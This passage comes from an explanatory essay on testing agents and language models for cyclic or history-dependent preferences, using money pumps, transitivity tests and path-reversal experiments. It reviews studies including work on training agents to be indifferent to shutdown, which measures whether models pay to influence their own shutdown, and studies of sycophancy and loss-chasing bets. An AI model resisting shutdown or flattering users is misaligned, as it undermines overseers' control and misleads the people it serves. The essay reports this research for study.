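An agent can learn to explore during training, and it will then keep exploring after its weights are frozen. Suppose that in every training episode one of two boxes, chosen at random, contains a reward, and a recurrent network has two tries at finding it. The best policy is to open either box and, if it is empty, open the other. Training stores this rule in the network's weights, while its recurrent state records which box it has tried. With its weights frozen, the agent still opens the right box after a route on which it found the left one empty, and vice versa.

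The tester could let the agent try both boxes on both routes, or show it what they contain. This may not be enough, because the network might have learned the cruder rule "open the box you didn't open last time", which worked just as well in training and would make the agent switch boxes even when it had nothing left to learn. Its policy would depend on history, but a habit left over from training is weak evidence that the agent cares about the past. The tester could check by putting a slightly larger reward in the box the agent has just opened and letting the agent see this. If the agent stops switching, the habit was probably only a way of breaking ties.

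### Chance rates for accidental cycles

An agent that flips a coin to decide each of three trades completes a paid lap one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). In ten attempts, it has a 74% chance of completing at least one. A tester who reports a successful money pump should therefore also report the number of failed attempts.

An agent that values the three items equally should refuse all three trades, since it would pay for each swap and gain nothing. If it wrongly accepts each trade 5% of the time, it completes a lap about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). If it values the items differently, only one or two of the trades may be mistakes. An agent that always accepts improvements then completes a lap once in 20 attempts if one trade is a mistake, or once in 400 if two are.

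These figures also assume that the agent's errors are independent, which is often false. If a person gets tired and accepts everything in 1% of 8,000 sessions, those sessions alone will produce 80 laps.

Random choice produces cycles at a different rate when the tester looks for them in separate choices between pairs. Three pairwise choices among three options have eight possible outcomes, of which six fit a ranking and two form a cycle. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* therefore uses six out of eight as the rate at which a fish choosing at random would appear consistent. The two-in-eight rate for cycles is double the rate for a paid lap because the cycle can run in either direction.

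An agent with a fixed ranking that errs with probability e on each pair produces a circle with probability e(1 − e). Suppose it ranks A above B above C. It produces a circle if it errs only on A and C, which has probability e(1 − e)², or only on the other two pairs, which has probability e²(1 − e). These add up to e(1 − e). With an error rate of 5%, the probability of a circle is 4.75%, or about one in 21. With an error rate of 50%, it is one in four, the same as for the randomly choosing fish.

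### Rankings that change

Some agents choose inconsistently because their tastes vary, even though their ranking is consistent at every moment. Suppose someone ranks apples, bananas and cherries in one of three ways, depending on her mood, and each mood is equally likely:

| Ranking, best first | Apple or banana | Banana or cherry | Cherry or apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, banana, cherry | Apple | Banana | Apple |
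| Banana, cherry, apple | Banana | Banana | Cherry |
| Cherry, apple, banana | Apple | Cherry | Cherry |
| **Majority** | Apple (2/3) | Banana (2/3) | Cherry (2/3) |

She usually chooses apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and cherries over apples. These majority choices form a cycle, although none of her rankings contains one.

A *random utility model* describes agents like her. For each choice, the agent draws a random utility for every option and picks the option with the highest. The draws for different options may be related, as when a mood affects several fruits at once. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that, for choices between two options, such a model is equivalent to a mixture of rankings.

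Not every pattern of choices can come from a mixture. Write P(A, B) for the probability of choosing A over B. Any mixture must satisfy the *triangle inequality*

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

for every three options in every order. To see why, take any single ranking and score 1 if A is above B, 1 if B is above C, and −1 if A is above C. The total can't be 2, because if A is above B and B is above C, A must also be above C. Since no ranking scores more than 1, no average of rankings does either. The woman with three moods scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly the limit.

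An agent with truly cyclic preferences that errs with probability e on each pair scores 2(1 − e) − e = 2 − 3e, so it breaks the inequality if e is less than 1/3. At higher error rates, its choices could also come from a mixture, so a tester can't detect the cycle from choice frequencies alone.

The inequality also limits how often an agent with changing rankings will pay for a lap. If it independently draws a new ranking for each trade, the probabilities of accepting the three swaps add up to at most 2, so their product is at most (2/3)³, or about 30%. The woman with three moods reaches this limit when the price is negligible. A completion rate well above 30% therefore suggests something other than independently changing rankings. If the woman's mood lasts for the whole lap, she never completes it, because any single ranking rules out at least one of the swaps.

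Some researchers use *weak stochastic transitivity* instead. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of worms choosing between odors, defines it as the requirement that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. The woman with three moods fails this test but satisfies the triangle inequality. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that neither condition implies the other. Probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C pass the weak test but break the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is above the limit of 1.

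The choice of criterion can affect who counts as irrational. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and colleagues, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that the study had used an index not based on any model of choice to identify intransitive people. They reclassified the participants using mixtures of rankings and weak stochastic transitivity. In another experiment, people with damage to part of the frontal lobe chose 15 times between each pair of five items. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tested their choices against the triangle inequality and concluded that their rankings varied but weren't cyclic.

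With up to five options, any choices that satisfy all the triangle inequalities can come from a mixture of rankings. With six or more, further conditions apply, and according to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022), a manageable list of them is out of reach. A computer can instead check whether some weighted average of all the possible rankings reproduces the observed choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses this kind of approach on seven moral principles, which have 5,040 possible rankings.

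### Agents trained to choose at random

Some agents are deliberately trained to choose randomly. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to have no preference about when they are shut down, hoping that more advanced agents trained this way would not resist shutdown. The agents collect coins on a small grid with a button that delays the end of the run. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and collects the best coins it can either way.

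Each agent plays a series of runs on the same grid, and its reward for a coin depends on what it did in earlier runs:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs in the series that had that length, and k is the number of lengths available. Thornley and colleagues set λ to 0.9, so repeating a length reduces the reward.

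Suppose there are two lengths and the agent always collects the best coins. Its first run earns 1. Its second earns 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.95 if it repeats the first length and 0.9^−0.5 ≈ 1.05 if it switches. Over two runs, the expected totals are:

| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always choose the same length | 1.95 |
| Flip a coin each time | 2.00 |
| Alternate | 2.05 |

Alternating would be best, but the agent would have to remember its previous choice. It observes only its position, which coins are left, and whether the button is still there, so it can't tell one run from the next and has to use the same probabilities in all of them. If it chooses the longer run with probability p, it repeats itself with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is smallest when p = ½. Thornley and colleagues prove that equal probabilities are also best for longer series and more lengths.

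The agent's choices don't depend on history, even though its reward does, because nothing carries information from one run to the next. A tester would therefore find the same choice probabilities after a long run as after a short one. If the designers gave the agent a memory that lasted between runs, the same reward would favor alternating, and a path-reversal test could detect that.

Thornley and colleagues measured randomness by entropy, which is 0 bits if an agent always chooses the same length and 1 bit if it chooses between two lengths equally often. In training, the agents came close to the ideal of 1 bit. Their entropy on the main example grid was 0.99 bits, compared with 0.20 for agents with an ordinary reward.

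Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with the same kind of reward on many grids. These agents receive the initial and present states of the current run and the amount of time left. Two routes to the same square could therefore lead to different choices if they began in different places or took different amounts of time. The original agents couldn't make either distinction.

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such grids. It chose the longer run on 436 of 1,000 new prompts and the shorter run on the rest. The entropy of its choice on each prompt averaged 0.97 bits, which is better evidence that it chose at random than these totals are. A model with no randomness could produce the same totals by always choosing the longer run on 436 of the prompts and the shorter run on the others.

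*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later post about this work, tested whether the training had just made language models more random. Two models received new prompts that let them pay a cost to make a later shutdown more likely. Added randomness would have moved the probability of paying towards 0.5, but it fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the Llama model also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so was free or beneficial, so part of its change may be a general avoidance of that option.

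Thornley and colleagues define a lack of preference as choosing at random, but random choice can have several causes. One is that the agent's ranking of the options varies. Gradually increasing a bonus on one option can distinguish this from the ties and preferential gaps discussed earlier, because an agent with a varying ranking will usually choose that option gradually more often as the bonus grows.

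Thornley and colleagues ran a related experiment in which the coin for one length was worth 1 and the coin for the other was worth between 0.01 and 100. They left out the division by m, so a more valuable coin earned more reward. When the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, entropy stayed above 0.5 bits, so the agents chose the rarer length at least 11% of the time. An indifferent agent would not respond to a bonus this way. However, Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each value, so the experiment doesn't show how any one agent would respond to a changing bonus.

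### Testing for history in the data

If an agent's policy depends only on the state, its action is independent of its history once we know the state:

P(action | state, history) = P(action | state)

Experimenters have to compare choice rates separately for each state. Suppose a robot goes left 90% of the time from square 1 and 10% of the time from square 2, whichever way it came. If the hall leads to square 1 in 80% of runs and the yard does in 20%, with the rest ending at square 2, the robot will go left in 74% of runs through the hall and 26% of runs across the yard. The 48-point difference comes entirely from how often each route leads to each square.

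The tester should count runs, not steps, because choices within a run are often correlated. If each run contributes m choices with a correlation of ρ between them, N choices in total carry roughly as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten runs of 100 choices and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 choices carry about as much information as 92 independent ones. The earlier sample-size formula should therefore use a number closer to 92 than to 1,000.

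One way to allow for this is the *bootstrap*. The tester draws whole runs at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the difference between routes. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies. If several runs share a task, the tester should draw whole tasks instead, keeping each task's runs together. Liu and Qian (2026) do this 100,000 times in *Reach or Solve?*.

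Testing many states also makes false alarms more likely. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level, an agent that ignores history has an 87% chance of producing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by 40 and require each result to be significant at 0.125%. A less strict method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported differences that are false alarms. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reports that its transitivity tests gave the same qualitative results with this kind of correction where it was appropriate.

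### Testing the environment

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, devised a test of whether the environment's next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). This test is easy to confuse with a test of the agent, but it assumes that the agent's actions depend only on the current state, and a path-reversal test is meant to check that assumption.

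Their method has four steps:

1. Train one program to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the previous state and action from the current ones.
2. Multiply the errors of the two programs and average the results. If the environment is Markov, the average should be close to zero, because surprises about the past are then no help in predicting the future.
3. Repeat this for many randomly chosen functions of the states and for different gaps in time, and take the largest average, ignoring its sign.
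4. Use a simulation to find how large this maximum would be by chance.

Taking the maximum and simulating its distribution corrects for the many comparisons. Using two programs also gives some protection against bad predictions, because the expected average is zero if either program is right. But if the agent's actions depend on history, a good backward prediction can no longer make up for a bad forward one.

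A tester can use the method to check a state description before testing an agent. If the description leaves out a spare battery in the hall, the robot's history will help predict how far it can drive, and with enough data the test should reject the Markov property. Shi and colleagues suggest adding the last few observations and actions to the state until the test no longer rejects. If the test still rejects no matter how many observations and actions are added, part of the environment is probably hidden.

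The same idea works for the agent's actions. One program predicts the action from the state, another predicts the route from the state, and the tester averages the product of their errors. Suppose half the runs reached a certain state by crossing the yard. The robot then went left in 80% of those runs and 40% of the others. The best predictions from the state alone are 60% for going left and 50% for having crossed the yard. The average product is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. It would be 0 if the route made no difference.

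### Comparing recorded runs

A tester who can't run new experiments may still have records of many runs, some of which pass through the same state. Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, group recorded steps by state to train language-model agents. In a household game and a simulated shopping site, they run each task eight times and group steps with identical observations. For free text, they group observations that are at least 90% similar. This looser matching is risky in a path-reversal test, since two long descriptions may differ only in whether a door is locked.

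Qi and colleagues also measure how much the model's action probabilities change when they remove the goal and the history from its prompt. A tester would remove only the history, because removing the goal may itself change how the agent acts. This comparison needs only one visit to a state. They note that their grouping method fails when a state appears only once, and that repeat visits are rarer when the agent has many possible actions.

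Two groups of runs that reach the same state may not be comparable if the agents chose their own routes, as the people on the stairs and the fire escape did. The agents' tasks can also differ. If robots cross the yard only when a delivery is urgent, the urgency rather than the route may explain what they do in room B.

Liu and Qian's experiment shows how much this kind of selection can matter. They compared two versions of a language model in a household game, one trained to imitate demonstrations and the other by reinforcement learning. The imitation version got within two actions of finishing in 13.3% of its runs, and the reinforcement-learning version in 82.5%. They then copied each of these nearly finished states and let both versions try to finish from it.

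| Who finishes | From 16 states the imitation version reached | From 99 states the reinforcement-learning version reached |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation version | 43.8% | 58.6% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 93.8% | 96.0% |

The imitation version did better from the states the other version had reached, but this doesn't show that its performance depended on who had taken the earlier steps. The two sets of states came from different mixes of tasks, and one set had only 16 states, so the difference could easily be chance.

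Leaving out runs that never arrive can also change the conclusion. Among runs that got close, having the reinforcement-learning version finish raised success by 50.0 points in the first set of states and 37.4 in the second. If we count every run and treat those that never got close as failures, the gains were 6.7 and 30.8 points, so the second set had the larger gain. In a path-reversal test, a route that stops weak robots will likewise leave a stronger group at the target state.

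Liu and Qian solve their problem by copying the environment, the history and the number of actions left, and changing only the agent. In a path-reversal test, the tester would instead change only the history.

Records alone can sometimes be nearly as good as an experiment. If a frozen program always starts from the same state with the same memory and chooses its route at random, only chance determines which runs take which route. The runs on each route are therefore comparable at the start, but the tester still has to check that runs don't drop out more often on one route than on the other.

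## What the tests have found in language models

Both tests should be easier to run on language models than on people, because a tester can give a model the same choice thousands of times, each time from an empty context. But published experiments that charge a model for each trade, or bring it to the same state by different routes, seem to be very rare. Most of the evidence comes from looser versions of the tests. To look for cycles, researchers ask a model which option it prefers in each of many pairs and check whether its answers fit a ranking. To look for effects of history, they track how its behavior changes over a conversation or a game.

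### Choices between gambles and portfolios

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles from experiments with people. In one set, the first gamble has a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later one has a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone might ignore the small difference in probability between neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize, but prefer the last gamble to the first because that difference is too big to ignore, so their choices would form a cycle.

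Song and colleagues gave each of the ten models every pair from five such sets, in both orders and six formats, with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. The models answered with a single token (a word or part of a word) and had no record of earlier choices. For each model, set and format, the researchers tested the answers against weak stochastic transitivity and against a mixture of rankings. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, and ten of those were tests of the mixture. All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

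These choices were hypothetical, since no model played a gamble. A habit of choosing by list position could also have hidden some cycles, because Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both listing orders. A model that always picked the first gamble listed would pick each gamble in a pair half the time. The triangle inequality would then give 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, well within the limit of 1, so the model would pass without having any preference between gambles.

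Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked at position directly. They asked twelve models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The models again answered with one token. For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster could read the score the model gave each answer before choosing.

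The models' preferences were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But moving an investment to a different place on the list could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third investment that was strictly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other. These shifts change a model's choice only when two options are nearly equal in value.

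A bias toward the option listed first could produce a false money pump, because near-ties are common in a costly-cycle test. Suppose a model values three investments equally, but the first position on the list is worth 5 cents to it. If the tester always lists the new investment first and charges 4 cents per swap, the model will pay 12 cents to end up with the investment it started with. Unlike a model with cyclic preferences, it would pay just as readily to go around the cycle in the opposite direction. Listing the options in random order would remove most of the problem.

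### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found much more inconsistency. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items with one another in each of four areas: which joke is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city has more inhabitants, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings. These questions were hypothetical too. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

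Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ranking plus independent noise could explain such answers. If it could, the answers would satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when each wording and each order was analyzed separately, so neither wording nor order can fully explain them.

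A model can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C only 60%, the model fails because 60% is less than 80%, but A still usually beats C. Two of the four areas are also about facts, such as the size of cities, where contradictory answers show inconsistent beliefs but give little evidence about the model's preferences.

The researchers propose that a language model has several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer, like the woman whose ranking of fruit depended on her mood. They suggest this comes from training on text by millions of authors with incompatible values. Their mixture model often predicted new choices better than a single noisy ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for people.

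The proposal doesn't explain all the inconsistencies. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and area, the mixture reduced to a single ranking, although the earlier test had found inconsistencies there that a single ranking with independent noise can't produce. Chawla and colleagues mention comparisons along several dimensions and noise correlated between items as other possible causes.

A trader could exploit a model with several rankings only if the model switches rankings during a lap, as with the woman's moods. Single comparisons can't show whether it does.

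Cycles also cause problems for developers who use one language model to judge another's answers. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) notes that these judges often prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, and proposes a training method that doesn't require the judge's preferences to form a ranking.

### From inconsistent answers to lost money

An inconsistent answer costs a model nothing until someone trades on it. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) describes ways to calculate how much a model could lose from such trades without carrying them out, including one that uses shopping.

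Suppose a model has $5 to spend. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, it buys one apple and two loaves. When apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, it buys two apples and one loaf. Each time, the other basket cost only $4, so the model appears to prefer each basket to the other. A trader could buy each basket when it costs $4 and sell it to the model when it costs $5, making $2 from the $10 the model spends.

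The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of such choices fits some utility function if and only if it contains no contradictions like this one, including those that run through longer chains of baskets. One measure of how serious a contradiction is, the *critical cost efficiency index*, is based on how far we would have to shrink the budgets to make it disappear. Here we would have to shrink them from $5 to $4, so the index is 0.8. A model with no contradictions scores 1. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, though it chose between only two goods and faced a limited number of budgets.

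The method's main advantage is a theorem that a model passes if and only if the answers it gave are consistent with maximizing a utility function. However, the method assumes that the model's preferences stay the same from one choice to the next, so each choice should be made in a new conversation. Andrews suggests using the size of the violations as a penalty in training, but warns that a consistent model could still have terrible goals.

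Andrews also cites a 2025 conference paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, *Dutch books and money pumps*, whose subject is closest to a costly-cycle test. By his account, they observe that a trader can exploit a model's intransitive rankings with a money pump, and process the model's answers afterward to reduce such weaknesses. He doesn't say whether any model paid for a trade. A model that states a cyclic ranking might still refuse the last swap when it sees the price, or look ahead and refuse an earlier one.

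The amount of reasoning may also matter. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but far fewer when models used more reasoning. The single-token experiments may therefore be weak evidence about an agent that reasons before it trades.

Inconsistent beliefs can cost money even if a model's preferences are consistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns, usually putting each question in a separate session. In one case, the answers were 0.4000 for a return in a lower range, 0.3833 for a return in the range just above it, and 0.8167 for a return in either range, although the first two add up to 0.7833.

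Suppose each probability is the price in dollars of a ticket that pays $1 if the return falls in that range. A model that holds the first two tickets could sell them for 78.33 cents and buy the third for 81.67 cents. It would then have a ticket that pays the same as the first two together, but 3.34 cents less in cash. This costly cycle comes entirely from the model's beliefs, so a tester who uses gambles as the items in a lap should check the model's probabilities first.

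A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a *Dutch book*. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee from each model with such bets. It ranged from about 0.2% of the amount staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase the profit tenfold. These profits are hypothetical, because no model had to accept a bet.

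### Does next-word prediction rule out consistent choice?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that because a language model works by predicting the next word, it is guaranteed to have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences, which would let someone money-pump it. He contrasts the model, which calculates how likely each possible next word is in a given text, with an agent in decision theory, which picks the action that best satisfies its desires, given its beliefs.

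A language model computes its choice between A and B from one text and its choice between B and C from another, and nothing in the computation forces the two choices to be consistent. Buchanan and Foster likewise say that the axioms they test don't follow from how language models work.

The strongest reply is that the answers don't have to disagree by much. A network can estimate the value of each option internally and then predict the word that names the better one. Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight model to follow a utility function they chose, and its choices closely matched the intended attitude to risk. The models they hadn't trained were already almost perfectly transitive. Some inconsistency may be unavoidable, but a money pump works only if the inconsistency is larger than the lowest price the tester can charge.

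According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, even an agent that has consistent preferences and maximizes expected utility needs foresight to avoid losing money in some infinite series of trades. Cyclic preferences, meanwhile, don't always expose an agent to losses.

Another reply, *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026), questions whether we should call such behavior irrational. It compares strange behavior in language models to the puzzles social scientists face when studying other cultures, and argues that some behavior is better explained in non-rational terms. The effect of list position seems to be a good example, because a tendency to pick the first option explains more than any theory of the model's preferences.

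### The same question after different conversations

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether a model's behavior in one turn of a conversation carries over to the next. They looked at wrong answers, refusals, and sycophancy, which is telling users what they seem to want to hear. Carryover here is the difference between two probabilities:

P(behavior now | behavior last turn) − P(behavior now | no behavior last turn)

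If the last turn makes no difference, this is zero. Simhi and colleagues ran 100 conversations for each combination of model and question set, first with similar questions in a row and then with the questions shuffled. In a smaller experiment with one model, Llama-3.1-8B, they compared answers to the same question after different earlier behavior. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Behavior | Similar questions | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only |
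|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (Natural Questions) | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong answers (TriviaQA) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusals (SORRY-Bench) | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusals (Do-Not-Answer) | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 14 | 6 | 13 |

The first two columns are averages over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Simhi and colleagues attribute the large numbers in the first column to an effect of history that disappears when the topic keeps changing. But a model with no memory could produce the same pattern. Suppose it refuses 90% of questions on half of all topics and 10% on the other half, and two questions in a row are always on the same topic. After a refusal, the topic is probably one with a 90% refusal rate, so the chance that the next question is also refused is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After an answer, the chance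 of a refusal is 18%. The difference is 64 points, slightly more than the real models showed, and shuffling the questions would reduce it to zero.

The third column is therefore the best evidence of an effect of history, and the closest any of these studies comes to a path-reversal test. The effects are mostly smaller there, but still present. Random choice can't easily explain them, because the models always used the most likely next token. In the conversations with similar questions, Llama gave both kinds of response to between 9% and 33% of the questions that came up more than once. Some of these may have been close decisions that a small change in the text was enough to reverse.

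The state wasn't fully matched, even with the question held fixed. Refusals usually followed more worrying questions than answers did, and a model may reasonably be more suspicious of someone who has just asked for something dangerous, which would be a difference in belief about the user. The model may also imitate the earlier replies in its context. A better test would also keep the earlier question the same and insert either a refusal or an answer as the model's reply to it. As with the gambles, the model's replies had no consequences.

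Simhi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with similar questions and found differences of 2 to 23 points for GPT-5 and −1 to 40 points for Claude. They didn't repeat the same-question comparison with either model.

### Betting after a loss

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to choices with consequences, because a model's bets determined how much simulated money it had left. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, played a slot machine that paid three times the bet with a probability of 30%, so each bet lost 10% on average. They started with $100 and could stop at any time. In half of the 19,200 games, every bet was fixed at $10, and in the rest the model chose how much to bet. Depending on the model, between 5% and 72% of the games with chosen bets ended in bankruptcy, compared with at most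 3.1% of the games with fixed bets.

When models chose their own bets, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win. With $10 bets, it rose by 10% after a loss. Lee and colleagues didn't match the balances, so the larger rise after a loss may partly reflect a smaller balance rather than loss chasing. If a model with $100 bets $20 and loses, another $20 bet is 25% of its remaining $80, so the share has risen by a quarter. After a win, another $20 bet is only 14% of the model's $140. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this effect of a falling balance.

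They also counted every decrease as zero. A model that varied its bets at random would therefore appear to raise them after both wins and losses, which makes the 28% hard to interpret.

The odds were the same after wins and losses, but only half of the prompts gave the 30% chance of winning, and half suggested that there might be a hidden pattern. A model could therefore use earlier results to look for a pattern, even if those results wouldn't otherwise affect its choices.

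In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, in 5% when it chose a bet once and kept it, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet of up to $70 each round. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from choosing again after a loss, but the options after a loss also differed. After losing a fixed $70 bet, the model had $30 left and could only stop or bet all of it, whereas when it could choose again, it could bet a few dollars and keep playing.

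Telling the models that the game loses money on average, and that stopping at once maximizes the expected amount, reduced bankruptcies with free bets. Llama's bankruptcy rate fell from 82% to 47%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 32% to 2%. Some of the original behavior may therefore have come from misunderstanding the game or what the user wanted.

The same slot machine would make a good path-reversal test. With $10 bets, a win adds $20 and a loss takes away $10, so the model ends up with $100 whether it wins once and then loses twice or loses twice and then wins. The tester could fix these three rounds in advance, state the odds, and then let the model choose its next bet. The model's prospects would be the same after either history, as they are in sunk-cost experiments, which look for effects of past spending.

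### An experiment that combines both tests

A language model may have no use for money, so the tester could require work instead of payment. Suppose an agent holds a ticket to write a poem, solve a puzzle or proofread a letter at the end of a session. Before that, it has to copy out some lines of data. A program tracks the ticket and the number of lines, and makes the agent do both jobs.

1. Check that the agent prefers to copy fewer lines when the final task is the same. Then use new conversations to find the most lines it would accept for each swap of tickets.
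2. Give every agent a puzzle ticket and assign it to one of three groups at random. The program takes the first group's ticket from puzzle to poem to proofreading and back to puzzle, and the second group's through the same tasks in the opposite order. Each exchange adds two lines, and the agents can't refuse. The third group starts with a puzzle ticket and six lines to copy.
3. Delete the agent's earlier reasoning, because the reasoning-swap experiment showed that a model may follow old reasoning instead of the facts. Keep the record of events, and state the present ticket and number of lines in the same words for all three groups.
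4. Offer a swap at a price below the agent's limit, and let it keep its ticket for free. Half of each group gets offers in one direction around the cycle and half in the other.
5. Continue until the agent refuses a swap or has completed three laps.

The first answer provides a path-reversal test because all three groups have the same ticket and the same amount of work. The later answers provide a costly-cycle test.

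| Agent | First answer after opposite routes | Later swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Has fixed values | Same | Refuses before completing a lap |
| Has cyclic preferences and doesn't plan ahead | Same | Pays for laps in one direction |
| Accepts every offer | Same | Pays for laps in both directions |
| Repeats the pattern it has just seen | Different | Pays for laps in the direction of its first route |

An agent of the last kind would look history-dependent, but it may only be continuing the text. To check, the tester can replace the record of events with the neutral description of the state and add one sentence giving the order in which the agent held the tickets. If the difference between the routes disappears, the agent was probably imitating the longer record. If the difference remains, it could still come from different beliefs, for example about which offers will come next.

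Three groups and two directions make six combinations. With 392 choices for each, the number calculated earlier for a difference of 10 percentage points, the experiment would take 2,352 conversations.
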